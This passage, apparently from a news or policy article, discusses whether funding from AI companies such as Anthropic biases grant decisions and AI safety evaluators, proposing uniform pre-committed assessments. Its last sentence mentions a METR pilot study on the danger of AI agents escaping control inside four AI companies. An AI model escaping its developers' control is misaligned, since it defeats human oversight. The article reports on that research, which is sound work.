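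Outsiders could learn more about how funders choose grantees by studying rejected applications. If groups that want binding limits on AI companies are rejected more often than equally good groups that want voluntary ones, and the gap widens as more Anthropic money arrives, critics will have a strong case. Transformer reported that METR had declined some donations to protect its impartiality, but funders rarely publish the names of applicants they turn down.

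The best evidence on whether evaluators censor themselves would come from assessing every company in the same way. When an evaluator asks several companies the same questions and commits in advance to publishing the answers, readers can see if it has gone easier on one of them. Favouritism is much harder to spot when each company negotiates its own terms. METR has already assessed several companies in a single pilot study, which examined the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
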